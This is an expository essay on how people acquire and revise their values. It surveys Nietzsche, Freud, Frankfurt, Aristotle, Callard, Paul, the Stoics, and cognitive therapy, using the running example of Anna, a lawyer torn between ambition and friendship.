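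In Katsafanas's reconstruction in *Value, Affect, Drive*, a drive is a lasting disposition towards a kind of activity, such as aggression or sex. A desire for an aspirin ends when the person takes one, but someone who vents an aggressive drive in a game of basketball soon needs another outlet, perhaps an argument or reckless driving. Drives also affect what people notice and how they interpret it. *Draft review of Katsafanas's "The Nietzschean Self"* gives the example of someone in an aggressive mood who mistakes a quick smile for a sneer, and so thinks he has good reason to answer angrily.

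If this is right, people's conscious reasons often come after the attitude they are supposed to support. Nietzsche writes in *The Gay Science* that a drive surrounds itself with "a resplendent retinue of reasons". In *Daybreak* he describes children who copy adults' likes and dislikes, later find themselves full of these feelings, and think it only decent to justify them. Elsewhere he compares a Christian who never considered any other religion to a man who drinks wine because he was born where people make it.

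Nietzsche thinks that drives explain self-control too. In *Daybreak*, he suggests that a man who tries to master one of his drives thinks that he himself is opposing it, when in fact a rival drive is. A man who fights his temper, for example, may be acting on his love of comfort or his fear of disgrace. Frankfurt would say that this man has taken sides against his temper, whereas Nietzsche would say that he has mistaken the rival drive for himself.

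On the simplest reading of Nietzsche, people value whatever their drives aim at. Katsafanas objects that by similar reasoning an alcoholic who hates his drinking would value alcohol. He proposes that a person values something if a drive gives her a lasting favourable orientation towards it and she does not disapprove of that orientation. On this account, people can have values they are unaware of. Nietzsche thought, for example, that many scholars who pursue truth whatever they must give up for it value self-denial without realizing it. The account also implies, contrary to Kubala, that Rafael does not value football.

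It is too easy to explain a choice by a drive after the choice has been made. If Anna goes to the client dinner, we can say her ambition was the stronger drive, and if she stays with her friend, we can say some other drive was. To predict what she will do, we would need to measure her drives independently of the choices they are meant to explain. We would also need experiments to find out how often the reasons people give are the real causes of their choices.

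### Williams on choosing a set of values

Nietzsche also urged people to create new values, which seems to require standing back from the old ones and choosing. Williams admired Nietzsche but denied that anyone surveys several sets of values and picks one. Queloz (2020), in *Choosing Values?*, reconstructs Williams's reasons. Suppose a woman compares her present values with a very different set. If she judges the new set by her present values, she will see a loss wherever it neglects something she now cares about. She wants to know how life would look to someone who lived by the new values, but she cannot judge by those values until she holds them.

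Sometimes a person has good grounds for trusting his present values over his future ones. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would change his mind by enchanting him, not by teaching him anything. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman has weaker grounds. He is a socialist who will inherit estates, and he arranges now to give them away because he might later change his mind. He may have a theory that people degenerate in middle age, but Williams points out that by then he will think the young are naive and have a theory to explain why.

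Williams also thinks people cannot value something just because it would be useful to value it. Two people may see that they would both do better if each cared about the other's welfare for its own sake, but seeing this does not make them care. The other's welfare has to make sense to them as something valuable, by engaging their emotions and connecting with other things they value. Williams says that people discover this value rather than create it by an act of will.

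His argument works best against replacing all one's values at once. As Queloz notes, members of a slave-holding society could recognize abolition as an improvement by values they already had. Changes of this kind leave some room for choice. Nietzsche seems to have seen the limits of wholesale revaluation, since he wrote in an 1887 note that it succeeds only when people already have new needs and are suffering under the old values.

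### Freud and the parents' demands

In another book, Nietzsche describes conscience as everything that people we respected or feared regularly demanded of us in childhood without giving a reason. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, tried to explain how such demands become part of a person. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he argued that young children have sexual and hostile wishes towards their parents, which he called the Oedipus complex. They give up these wishes, partly out of fear, and identify with their parents instead. The parents' prohibitions then form a part of the child's mind, the superego, which punishes disobedience with guilt.

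Freud thought that much of the superego is unconscious because it develops out of the child's struggle with the forbidden wishes, which the child represses. A man might therefore work himself to exhaustion without knowing whose demand he was trying to meet. Freud later added that children model their superego on their parents' superegos more than on their parents' behavior, which would help explain how values pass down through generations.

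The theory is hard to test. It implied that strict parents produce a strict superego, but in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) Freud accepted that children of lenient parents can also have a harsh conscience, which he explained by saying that they turn their own aggression inwards. Because the theory can explain a harsh conscience after either upbringing, finding one gives it little support.

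Later psychologists kept some of Freud's broad claims. Drew Westen argued in "The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud" (1998) that research supports the ideas that much of mental life is unconscious, including feelings and motives, and that people can have conflicting feelings about the same person. Developmental psychologists still study how children internalize their parents' standards, but few appeal to the Oedipus complex. In a 1997 study, Grazyna Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, while a secure attachment to the mother predicted one in fearless toddlers. Most psychologists have also abandoned Freud's claim that women have weaker superegos than men.

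Repression is more contested. David Holmes reviewed sixty years of laboratory research in 1990 and concluded that it provided no good evidence for repression. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green reported that people who repeatedly tried not to think of a word were later less able to recall it. But their participants were deliberately suppressing ordinary words, whereas Freud thought that the mind automatically shuts out threatening wishes. The claim that Anna has repressed her father's priorities is much more speculative than the claim that she absorbed them without noticing.

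### What an inability to stop caring proves

Frankfurt often supports his view by saying that love is not under people's immediate control. Moran points out that very little is, since people cannot get to work or recall a forgotten name just by deciding to. They cannot believe whatever they like either, but they are active when they reason their way to a belief. Moran thinks they can be active in caring too. Someone may ask herself what satisfies her about her work and how it fits with her other commitments, and come to care about it differently as a result, without making an arbitrary choice.

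People can also try to change what they care about by indirect means. Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, describes Martin, an executive devoted to his career. Martin misses his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games, and it bothers him that he feels no great loss. He decides that he wants to care. At first he has to force himself to go to the games, pay attention and react as an interested father would. If this works, he will eventually hope that his daughter's team wins without having to remind himself to. Helm admits that it may fail and leave Martin with only a habit of pretending.

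Someone who cannot stop caring at will may still be able to stop over time, and she may have chosen to start. Frankfurt has a stronger case in mind, in which a wholehearted lover cannot bring herself to take even indirect steps against her love. But she cannot do so because she has no wish to, and the steps might work if she took them.

It can also be difficult to tell whether someone cannot do something or only finds it very hard. Frankfurt discusses American officers who refused to launch nuclear missiles when they believed that the order was not a drill. He takes such cases to show that some actions are unthinkable for a person. Davenport suggests that the officers may only have found launching the missiles much harder than they had expected.

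### Ends that do not yet move a person

Frankfurt would probably say that Martin must already care about being a good father, or he would have no motive to change. Davenport thinks Martin need not already care, because people can recognize that something is worth caring about before it moves them, and can then generate the motivation to pursue it. He calls this *projective motivation*. It takes longer than an instant decision, and it is not a way of satisfying a desire the person already had.

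Suppose a man with no interest in birds learns that developers are about to drain the last marsh near his town. He decides that the marsh is worth saving and starts going to meetings, and after some months he cares a great deal about it. Davenport would say that he set himself a new end because he saw its value. Frankfurt could reply that the man must already have had some concern, perhaps for his town or for living things, that the marsh engaged.

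A case that would settle the matter is hard to find, because almost everyone has concerns broad enough to explain a new one. But if a vague wish to do something worthwhile counts as an earlier concern, Frankfurt's claim that people start from what they already care about rules out very little. Davenport faces a different difficulty. In *Will as Commitment and Resolve*, he argues that caring requires objective values, which give people rational grounds for setting new ends, but Frankfurt denies that there are any such values.

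This disagreement also affects Frankfurt's argument that people *need* volitional necessities. He thinks that someone who could care about anything would have no basis for choosing, so her choices would be arbitrary. Taylor made a similar objection to Sartre. If Davenport is right, the values such a person recognizes would give her a basis for choosing, even if there were nothing she was unable to stop caring about.

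### What it is to identify with a desire

If identifying with a desire were a choice, Frankfurt's view would become a version of the view that people choose their values. In his early work, he explained identification in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's other desires. An addict identifies with his desire to stay clean because that is the desire he wants to act on. But it is unclear why a second-order desire should represent his own point of view. He might have picked it up from a nagging brother and resent it. A third-order desire to be rid of that second-order desire would raise the same question.

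Frankfurt next tried to stop the regress by appealing to a wholehearted decision, which does look like a choice. Later he proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire endorsing it and is satisfied with that endorsement. Helm explains that this satisfaction is just the absence of any tendency to change, not a further attitude that might itself need endorsing.

Helm doubts that this captures caring. A man might want to be moved by a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, feel no conflict about it, and still not care about them. A parent whose child has spurned him might wish he cared less, yet care as much as ever. Helm thinks, much as Jaworska does, that to care about something is to have a pattern of emotions and desires centred on it. A person can have this pattern without ever reflecting on it. Helm's example is a 1950s housewife who takes pride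 in a well-run home but has never asked herself whether she wanted to run one.

This is a better account than Frankfurt's because it explains how people can care about things they have never endorsed and fail to care about things they have endorsed. It also implies that people mostly find their cares in themselves, although they can change them, as Martin tries to do. It does not settle which cares people should side with when their cares conflict, and Jech argues that Frankfurt cannot settle this either. If nothing has authority except what people already care about, someone who disowns a desire may only be deceiving herself about what she cares about.

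Anna is in some danger of this. She could tell herself that her ambition is really her father's and keep arranging her life around it. Frankfurt would advise her to worry less about where it came from and find out how much she cares about it now. She could turn down a few client dinners and notice whether she feels relieved or uneasy. She could also ask herself whether she would be glad if her ambition faded. If she would be, she is a little like the unwilling addict. If the thought alarms her, she probably cares about her standing and doesn't just want it.

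Anna may find that she cares a great deal about both her standing and her friends. Frankfurt regards a divided will as a kind of irrationality, like holding contradictory beliefs. Moran replies that conflicting aims can both be worth pursuing, whereas contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. If Anna gave up one of her aims just to stop feeling torn, she might never discover that some of her clients would have been happy to meet for lunch, which could have let her keep both.

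## The view that values are learned through practice

On a third view, people acquire many of their values by working at them. A man may join a choir because he suspects there is more in Bach than he can hear, and after some years of rehearsals come to love the music for its own sake. He could not have started loving it just by deciding to, and he did not find out that he had loved it all along. When he joined, he only partly understood the music he was trying to learn to love. Philosophers who hold this view must therefore explain how people can work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp.

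### Aristotle on habit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares becoming good to learning a craft. People can see before they use their sight, but they become builders only by building and lyre players only by playing the lyre. In the same way, he thinks, they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. He holds that people have a natural capacity for virtue and develop it through practice.

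The idea that people become just by doing just acts can look circular, because someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle answers that a schoolboy can write a grammatical sentence by following his teacher's instructions without knowing any grammar. Similarly, a child can share her sweets because her father told her to. A generous person would share them knowing what she was doing, for its own sake, and from a settled character. Aristotle treats pleasure in the act as a sign of whether the learner has reached that stage. A man who turns down a third glass of wine is temperate if he is glad to do so, but not yet if he resents it.

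It is less clear how practice changes what people enjoy. Repetition alone does not seem to be enough, since many children practise the piano for years and end up hating it. Myles Burnyeat suggested in "Aristotle on Learning to Be Good" (1980) that practice is also a way of finding things out. A child who shares her sweets may discover a pleasure in sharing that nobody could have described to her.

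Aristotle also considers an excuse for bad character. People pursue what seems good to them, and what seems good depends on what they are like, so perhaps they cannot help it. He replies that people are part-causes of their own characters, and therefore of how things seem to them. A man who ignores his doctors may reach a point where he cannot recover just by wishing to, but he could have avoided getting ill. The word "part" is important because Aristotle also thinks that the habits people form from youth make "all the difference", and children mostly do not choose those habits. Frankfurt, by contrast, thinks that a man can be responsible for his character whoever formed it.

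### Callard's problem of self-creation

Adults have more say in what they value, but it is puzzling how even an adult could give herself a new value. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, turns Strawson's regress into a dilemma. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she has only worked out what they imply and has not really changed. If it does not, she acquired it by luck or outside influence, and the change is not her own doing.

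Callard's change of diet illustrates the first possibility. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard recalls visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian and repeatedly refusing the meat they had cooked. She decided that this made her a bad guest, and set out to enjoy meat as well as eat it. This does not show that she acquired a new value, because she could have given up on hospitality instead. If she kept it because she cared about it more, her existing values determined the choice, and if she kept it for no reason, the outcome was arbitrary. Callard uses the term "self-cultivation" for changing oneself to serve a value one already has.

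Endorsing a new value does not solve the problem either. Williams argued that people do not come to value something just by seeing that valuing it would be useful. Callard thinks the same is true of judging that they *ought* to value it, because judging that one ought to feel something does not even tend to produce the feeling.

Callard's solution is that the value a person is learning can guide her before she fully has it. Suppose a student in a music appreciation class has some sense of what other people hear in classical music and wants to hear it too. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't back out and see a film instead. She cares a great deal about her teacher's approval. During the slow movement she pinches herself to stay awake, which nobody who loved the music would need to do. According to Callard, the pinching is a response to the value of music only because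 the student is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself.

Callard calls this process aspiration, and says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates an understanding she does not yet have. Part of the reason makes sense to her now, such as pleasing her teacher or earning the chocolate bar she has promised herself for sitting through an opera. The rest is the value of music itself, which she can properly appreciate only later. Callard's account avoids the dilemma because the student's new value does not follow from her old ones, but her efforts are not random. They are guided by the appreciation she is working towards.

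According to Callard, the student's present inkling, not her later appreciation, causes her to go to concerts. The later appreciation is only the standard for judging whether her efforts were any good. Similarly, a beginner learning a language tries to match a native speaker's vowels before she can hear exactly how her own differ.

A sceptic could say that the student already valued music a little and built on this, or that music might have served a general aim she already had, such as being well-rounded or doing something with her life. Callard replies that a general aim does not explain why someone ends up devoted to music rather than medicine. The change was luck if she picked music at random, and self-cultivation if she picked it because it suited desires she already had. Callard thinks the better explanation is often that the student gradually learned what was good about music.

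This is a good argument that learning occurs, but it does not show that learners need a special kind of reason. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that the learners Callard describes respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them, and that she replaces the simpler idea of partly grasping a reason with something more baffling. Most people who learn to love classical music probably enjoy some of it from the start. Callard's account is more useful for explaining why they do not trust their own reactions. Someone bored by a film usually concludes that the film was boring, but a student bored by a late Beethoven quartet may conclude that she has missed something.

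### Putting a value into words

People who half grasp a value often try to say what it is. Charles Taylor calls this articulation and argues that it changes what it describes. In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man", he rejects two simpler accounts of how words relate to feelings. The first is that words label feelings that would be the same without them. Taylor objects that a powerful novel can introduce a reader to an emotion she had not been aware of, and that her new ability to recognize it cannot be neatly separated from a change in her ability to feel it. The second is that a feeling is whatever a person thinks it is. He objects that people cannot make themselves accept just any description, and that some they gladly accept are self-deceiving.

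In "Responsibility for Self", Taylor describes a man who is trying to eat less and sees his struggle as a matter of dignity. Then someone persuades him that it is only a question of how to get the most satisfaction. He may still crave cream cake and be unhappy about eating it, but he no longer feels degraded, so he experiences the struggle differently.

Taylor argues that a description of a feeling can be wrong even if it changes the feeling, because mistakes about oneself affect the quality of what one feels and show up as inauthenticity or repression. A more ordinary way to check a description is to see whether it fits how the person reacts in other cases. Suppose a man resents a colleague's promotion and tells himself that this is because he cares about fairness. If he is indifferent to unfair promotions in every other department, he was wrong about what was bothering him, even if saying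 it has made him care slightly more about fairness. Many descriptions cannot be checked this way because they imply little about how a person would react elsewhere. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves the idea of articulation badly underexplained, and the complaint seems fair when it comes to the accuracy of descriptions.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in choices that are harder to undo than studying music, which a student can stop after a term. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what it is like only when she has it, and that changes what she cares about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

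Paul argues that a woman cannot decide whether to have a child by comparing life as a parent with the life she has now, even if she has the money, health and partner she would need. The usual method is to give each outcome a value, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the higher total, but Paul argues that she cannot do this because she does not know what being a parent would be like for her. Having a child may also change her values, so that she would judge the result by different standards from those she used to make the choice. Other parents can tell her they are happy, but parenthood may have changed them into people who welcome it.

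In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul argues that a woman's decision about whether to have a child cannot be rational if she bases it on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. She could still decide rationally on other grounds, such as a religious duty.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that decision theory can be adapted. The woman can treat her future reactions as one more thing she is uncertain about. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth –5, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 – 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. She should then prefer it to a childless life worth 4.

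Pettigrew deals with the change in her values by letting her combine the values of her present and future selves. Suppose she now rates parenthood at 2 but would rate it at 8 once she was a parent, and would rate a childless life at 4 both now and then. If she gives her future self a weight of *w*, parenthood is worth 2(1 – *w*) + 8*w*, which is more than 4 whenever *w* is greater than one third. This makes the problem manageable but does not tell her what *w* should be. Someone who thinks her present values should settle the matter will set it at zero.

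In *Transformative Experience*, Paul proposes that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like, even if they turn out not to enjoy it. Callard objects that this reason is too general. The same wish for discovery would be a reason to have a child or to emigrate, but people who long for a child do not usually think that emigrating would do as well.

Callard also doubts that becoming a parent is a single leap. As Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration*, Callard's book on the subject, prospective parents imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with other people's children. A couple says "let's go for it" in the middle of this longer process. This describes well how many people become parents, but it does not fully answer Paul, since a woman can babysit her nephews every weekend for a year and still not know what it would be like to have a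 child of her own.

### Telling learning from indoctrination

A man who joins a sect may do everything the music student does. He gets up for early prayers that don't move him, asks his teachers whether he is making progress, treats his boredom as a sign of how much he still has to learn, and admires the person he hopes to become.

Callard distinguishes changing oneself from being changed by asking whether the person is responding to what she takes to be reasons. This test rules out hypnosis, but it doesn't rule out recruitment into a sect, because the recruit thinks he has excellent reasons. Callard also says she assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. That assumption is reasonable in a theory of moral progress, but it doesn't help someone who has been in the sect for three months work out whether he is making progress.

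In Callard's description of good teaching, an aspirant leans on her teachers less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. Callard remembers a teacher who would respond to a student's remark by asking for another sentence, and who stopped teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious about what other people had to say. A manipulative leader is more likely to want his followers to depend on him. It is also a good sign if learners can use what they have learned to criticise their teachers, and if they can leave, as Callard did when she gave up a doctorate in classics for one in philosophy.

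These signs can mislead, since a clever recruiter may train disciples who argue fluently without him, and a novice in a decent monastery may promise lifelong obedience. Asking whether other people shaped the learner's habits is not enough either. Aristotle thought that every legislator tries to make citizens good by forming their habits, and that good constitutions differ from bad ones in how well this works. In difficult cases, we have to ask whether what the person is learning to value is worth valuing. On a desire-based theory of reasons, a contented convert with no false beliefs or conflicting desires would be no worse off than a contented music lover. Anyone who thinks the convert has still learned the wrong thing needs a value-based theory.

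### Values that take no effort

People acquire many values without working at them. Rafael started watching football in pubs and came to care who won. Many parents love a baby before they have had time to practise. Callard accepts that other people manage children's early ethical development, and that a single experience may sometimes be enough to explain an adult's new value. But she thinks a single experience is unlikely to explain how someone comes to value a demanding pursuit. A man living in Osaka might become interested in food by accident, but she doubts that accident could explain a connoisseur's passion for it.

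Effort may explain less than Callard thinks. A woman whose parents played Schubert at breakfast may love him as much as the student who pinched herself to stay awake at concerts. Perhaps the student, too, came to love the music mainly because she heard so much of it. Testing this would require comparing people who had heard the same amount of music, only some of whom were trying to appreciate it. Even if effort does matter, the student's first glimpse of the music's value came to her without effort, much as Frankfurt says love does, and she then decided to act on it.

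### What Anna could practise

Anna might want to care more about friendship because she has read that lonely people die younger. If she books a weekly dinner with friends for that reason, Callard would call it self-cultivation. But Anna may be more like Sheila, an example of Callard's, who has been single for years and starts dating. Sheila is not lonely or bored, and her life is complete on its own terms, but she suspects that those terms are a bit narrow. Anna may likewise suspect that her friends get something from one another that she has been missing.

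Anna will probably be bad at it at first. Callard observes that when someone trying to become kinder hurts another person, worry about her own progress distracts her from that person's suffering. While a friend describes her divorce, Anna might be noticing how well she is listening. Callard thinks this self-absorption is normal in a learner. But if Anna is still monitoring her own performance after several years, she may be treating friendship as another kind of professional standing.

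How she describes the problem may also make a difference. If she tells herself that she has been neglecting her contacts, she will probably send some emails, but if she tells herself that she let her friend down by missing her birthday, she may feel ashamed and go round to apologize. Taylor would expect the second description to change what the friendship means to her. That description could still be inaccurate, for instance if the friend was relieved to have a quiet evening.

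None of this shows that Anna should care more about friendship. She may have acquired her ambition in the same way, by forcing herself through dull contracts as a trainee until she began to admire a well-drafted one. Practice could strengthen either value, so she still has to judge which is more worth strengthening. Learning friendship, unlike learning to enjoy Schubert, also requires other people. Aristotle remarks that people may quickly wish to be friends, but that friendship takes time and familiarity, so Anna's friends would have to be willing to spend some of their evenings with her.

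## The view that values are stored judgements which reason can examine

On a fourth view, desires and emotions express judgements about what is good, bad or worth doing. People form many of these judgements early in life and then stop noticing them, so the feelings seem to arise by themselves. But an old judgement can still be true or false, and someone who works out what she has been assuming can ask whether she was right. If this view is correct, people can check their values without relying only on other things they happen to care about.

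### The Stoics on passions

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoics denied that the mind has an irrational part that produces feelings on its own. They held that people receive impressions of things and then accept or reject these impressions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Stoicism, someone who feels a passion such as grief or fear has accepted both that something good or bad is present or on its way and that a certain reaction to it is appropriate. A man who weeps on learning that he has heart disease has accepted that illness is bad for him and that weeping is appropriate.

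The Stoics thought he was wrong on both counts, because they held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. In their view, health, wealth and reputation make no difference to happiness, although it normally makes sense to pursue them. The Stoics could therefore let Anna work for her professional standing, but if she was miserable about losing it, they would say she had mistaken it for something good.

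Ancient critics replied that if people do everything for the sake of happiness, and reputation adds nothing to happiness, nobody has a reason to pursue reputation. One modern defence of the Stoics is that happiness depends on choosing well, not on getting what one chose, much as a dancer can dance well without acquiring anything. But few people will accept the Stoic conclusion that a virtuous person is just as happy under torture. If Anna doesn't accept the Stoic theory of what is good, she could trace her distress to the judgement that social standing is good and decide that the judgement is correct.

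Someone can also be right that something is bad but wrong about how to react to it. Cicero tells how Alcibiades wept when Socrates convinced him that he lacked virtue. By Stoic standards Alcibiades did lack virtue, which the Stoics considered the only good, so a Stoic could object only to his weeping.

The Stoics thought that some false judgements become settled conditions, such as love of money or wine, which they called diseases of the mind. Shogry, in *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism*, argues that these conditions affect how things strike a person before she accepts or rejects anything. A lover of wine, for example, might see an open bottle as an invitation to drink, while his neighbour would not.

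### Ellis's "musts" and Beck's hidden rules

Albert Ellis, an American psychologist who gave up psychoanalysis in the 1950s, took from the Stoic Epictetus the idea that people's opinions about events upset them more than the events do. In his ABC model, an activating event (A) leads to an emotional consequence (C) by way of a belief (B). He thought the most harmful beliefs are demands. A man who would like his boss's approval is disappointed if he doesn't get it, but a man who thinks he *must* have it is devastated. Ellis tried to convince people that they could want approval without needing it.

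The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy for depression in the 1960s. He noticed that quick, unprompted thoughts, which he called automatic thoughts, often came between an event and a patient's reaction. He traced these thoughts to more general rules that the patient might never have put into words. In *CBT: A Philosophical Critique*, the clinical psychologist Richard Gipps quotes typical rules from Melanie Fennell's account of the treatment, including "I must do well at everything I undertake" and "My worth depends on what other people think of me". According to the theory, painful early experiences lead people to adopt such rules, which then have little effect until something activates them.

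If Anna went to a cognitive therapist, their notes might look like this:

| Step | Anna's notes |
|---|---|
| Situation | The senior partner praised a colleague's work in a meeting and didn't mention mine. |
| Automatic thought | "He thinks I'm not up to the job." Shame: 80 out of 100. |
| Underlying rule | "If I am not admired, I am worthless." |
| Test | Admit in a meeting that I don't know something. Prediction: 90 per cent chance that people will treat me with contempt. |
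| Revised rule | "I enjoy being admired, but I can do good work and be a good friend without it." |

The therapist gets from the automatic thought to the rule by asking Anna what it would mean about her if the partner did think that, then asking the same question about each answer. Therapists call this the downward arrow. Anna then carries out the test. Two colleagues say they didn't know the answer either, and nobody else reacts.

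This is evidence against her prediction, but not against her rule, which is about what she would be worth if people *did* despise her. So the therapist might ask Anna about a friend who works in a garden centre and whom nobody particularly admires. Anna does not think this friend is worthless, so she is judging herself by a standard she would not apply to anyone else. Ellis would probably have started with the rule and asked why the contempt of an entire law firm would make her worthless.

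Anna still values admiration at the end of this process, but she has lost a reason for thinking she cannot do without it.

### Rand and Branden on unexamined premises

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand applied a similar idea to values in general. In passages collected by the Ayn Rand Institute, she described emotions as "lightning calculators" that show whether something furthers or threatens a person's values. She thought people are born able to feel but without values, and that they either choose their values by thinking or accept them by default, for instance by imitating others or trusting an authority. In her view, someone with a puzzling emotion should ask what she feels and why, find the premise behind the feeling, and correct it if it is wrong.

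Rand compared the subconscious to a computer that the conscious mind programs, well or badly. Another collection from the Ayn Rand Institute contrasts this with Freud's unconscious. On its account, the subconscious has no purposes of its own and holds only what a person acquired consciously, so the conscious mind can always find out what is there. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Sense of Life* adds that children begin to sum up their choices and experiences into a general feeling about the world long before they could state it as a philosophy. Nathaniel Branden, a psychologist who was Rand's close associate until she broke with him in 1968, concluded in a 1969 book that reason and emotion never really conflict, and that when they seem to, the person holds two conflicting ideas and is unaware of one of them.

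This theory explains how Anna could be responsible for a value she never chose. She may have absorbed from her father the premise that people are worth what others in their profession think of them, and then failed to question it for twenty years.

Enright's sympathetic critique, *If "Emotions Are Not Tools of Cognition," What Are They?* (2002), finds Rand's theory inconsistent. Rand holds that a person's reasoning mind determines what she values, but also that people pick up values by "social osmosis", and in one essay she describes children doing so before they can reason. Enright asks who makes the choice when someone accepts a value by default. In the same essay, Rand describes a nursery-school child who feels unclean when he deceives people, and she treats the feeling as a warning from nature. It is hard to see how nature could warn him if he has no innate standard of good and bad.

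Rand's followers could give up the claim that people start without values and still hold that adults can examine the values they have. They would have more trouble defending the claim that the conscious mind can always find the premise behind a value. A person who looks for a premise will usually come up with a plausible one, and she needs some way to tell whether she held it before she looked.

### Whether a desire is a belief

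Rand thought that judgements cause emotions. The philosopher Alex Gregory goes further with desires, arguing in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that wanting to do something is the same thing as believing that one has a reason to do it. The reason can be slight and need not be moral. Someone who wants to read a science fiction novel may believe only that it would be fun.

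If Gregory is right, it is easy to explain why desires respond to evidence. For example, when a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks if you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory's theory also solves a puzzle about morality. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs and seem able to move people to act, but many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that only desires can do that. All three claims can be true if some beliefs are desires.

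Hunger looks like a counterexample, since it comes and goes regardless of what a person thinks she has reason to do. Gregory answers that feeling hungry is different from wanting to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a guest who is already full may want to eat out of politeness.

In 1988 David Lewis raised a mathematical objection to a related thesis, that a desire is as strong as the person's degree of belief that its object would be good. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm will promote her and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that promotion would be good. Someone who knows the truth then tells her only that at least one of these is so. Of four equally likely cases, this rules out the one in which she isn't promoted and promotion wouldn't be good. Promotion would be good in two of the remaining three, so her confidence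 that it would be good should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But because she isn't promoted in the case she ruled out, she has learned nothing about what promotion would be like and has no reason to want it more. Her desire therefore no longer matches her belief. Huw Price replied that her desire should match her confidence that promotion would be good *given that she gets it*. That stays at 1/2, so his version avoids the problem.

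### Feelings that outlast the belief

Many people fear spiders they believe are harmless. If fear were a judgement that something is dangerous, it should disappear when the person learns that the thing is harmless. Gipps also points out that strong coffee can make someone anxious even if he thinks it is decaffeinated.

The Stoics could partly answer this, because they allowed that even a perfectly wise person might have involuntary reactions, such as turning pale, before accepting any judgement. That accounts for someone who flinches at a spider and then carries on reading, but not for someone who refuses to enter her own bathroom for a week because of one. Branden could say that she still subconsciously believes the spider is dangerous. But if her fear is the only sign of this belief, he has redescribed the fear without explaining it.

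Fear of a spider that one knows is harmless is more like an optical illusion than a judgement. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Some philosophers think that desires are also appearances, in which something seems good, rather than beliefs that it is good. Gregory objects that when appearances and beliefs diverge, desires follow beliefs. A film about a king's speech impediment may look extremely dull in the trailer, but people may still want to see it if their friends recommend it. He is probably right about films, but fear of the spider suggests that some feelings do not follow beliefs, so the view that values are stored judgements may be true of only some values.

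Gipps also objects that beliefs often come from feelings. He discusses a patient who told Ellis he felt there was something rotten about him. Ellis answered that this feeling was largely a belief, because the patient would not feel rotten if he really believed he was a fine person. Gipps replies that the patient would equally have believed he was a fine person if he had felt good about himself. Someone who fails the exams for the career he always wanted may be miserable simply because he has lost it, and only later start to believe he can never be happy in any other.

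He also doubts that therapists are uncovering a fully formed belief. A frightened person may not distinguish what she fears from what she thinks will happen. When a therapist asks her to estimate the chance of it happening as a percentage, she turns a vague dread into a claim she can check. If he is right, part of Anna's rule may not have existed until she put it into words, much as Taylor would expect.

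### Weakness of will

People often fail to do what they believe they have most reason to do. Gregory imagines Sally, who knows that smoking is expensive and bad for her but goes on smoking. He thinks she wants to stop but lacks the motivation, though it is natural to say that she believes she should stop but doesn't want to. If anyone asked her which she preferred, he thinks, she would say she wanted to stop. He says that desires can motivate people but don't always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always.

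Gregory also has to explain the opposite case, in which Amy, a heroin addict, craves the drug although she believes she has very little reason to take it. He suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her much more than it should, or that a drive that isn't a desire may be compelling her, or both.

These replies are consistent, but they limit how much Amy could correct by examining her desires, because her belief about heroin is already roughly right. Gregory also concedes something to Nietzsche by allowing for drives that don't respond to reasons.

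### Whether therapists correct false attitudes or unhelpful ones

According to Fennell, the therapist and patient look for a new rule that is "more moderate and realistic". But a belief can help a patient even if it is false. The senior partner may really think that Anna isn't up to the job, and if her therapist persuades her otherwise, she will feel better but be mistaken about what the partner thinks.

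In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that mildly depressed students were better than others at judging how little control they had over a light. This suggested that therapists might be replacing accurate beliefs with comforting ones. Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and did not get the same result. There is therefore little reason to think depressed people generally see things more clearly, though a particular patient's gloomy belief may be true.

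It is harder to say what would make Anna's rule false, because no experiment can measure what a person is worth. Ellis argued that it makes no sense to rate a whole person, as opposed to the things she does. A therapist who doesn't want to rely on this can still point out that the rule conflicts with Anna's opinion of her friend at the garden centre. But that conflict is a structural irrationality, and Anna could remove it by deciding that her friend is worthless too. The therapist can't call this a mistake without making a claim about what people are worth. Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", a philosophical test of desires rather than a treatment, is meant to avoid such claims.

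### What the trials show

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) combines questioning thoughts with changing behaviour. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues analysed 375 randomised trials of it with 32,968 adults, according to Psychiatric News' *CBT Most Effective for PTSD, Specific Phobias* (2025). In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), they conclude that it is probably effective for depression, anxiety disorders and several other conditions. The measured benefit varied with the comparison group. It was more than 0.94 standard deviations compared with people on a waiting list, and between 0.22 and 1.13 compared with people receiving usual care.

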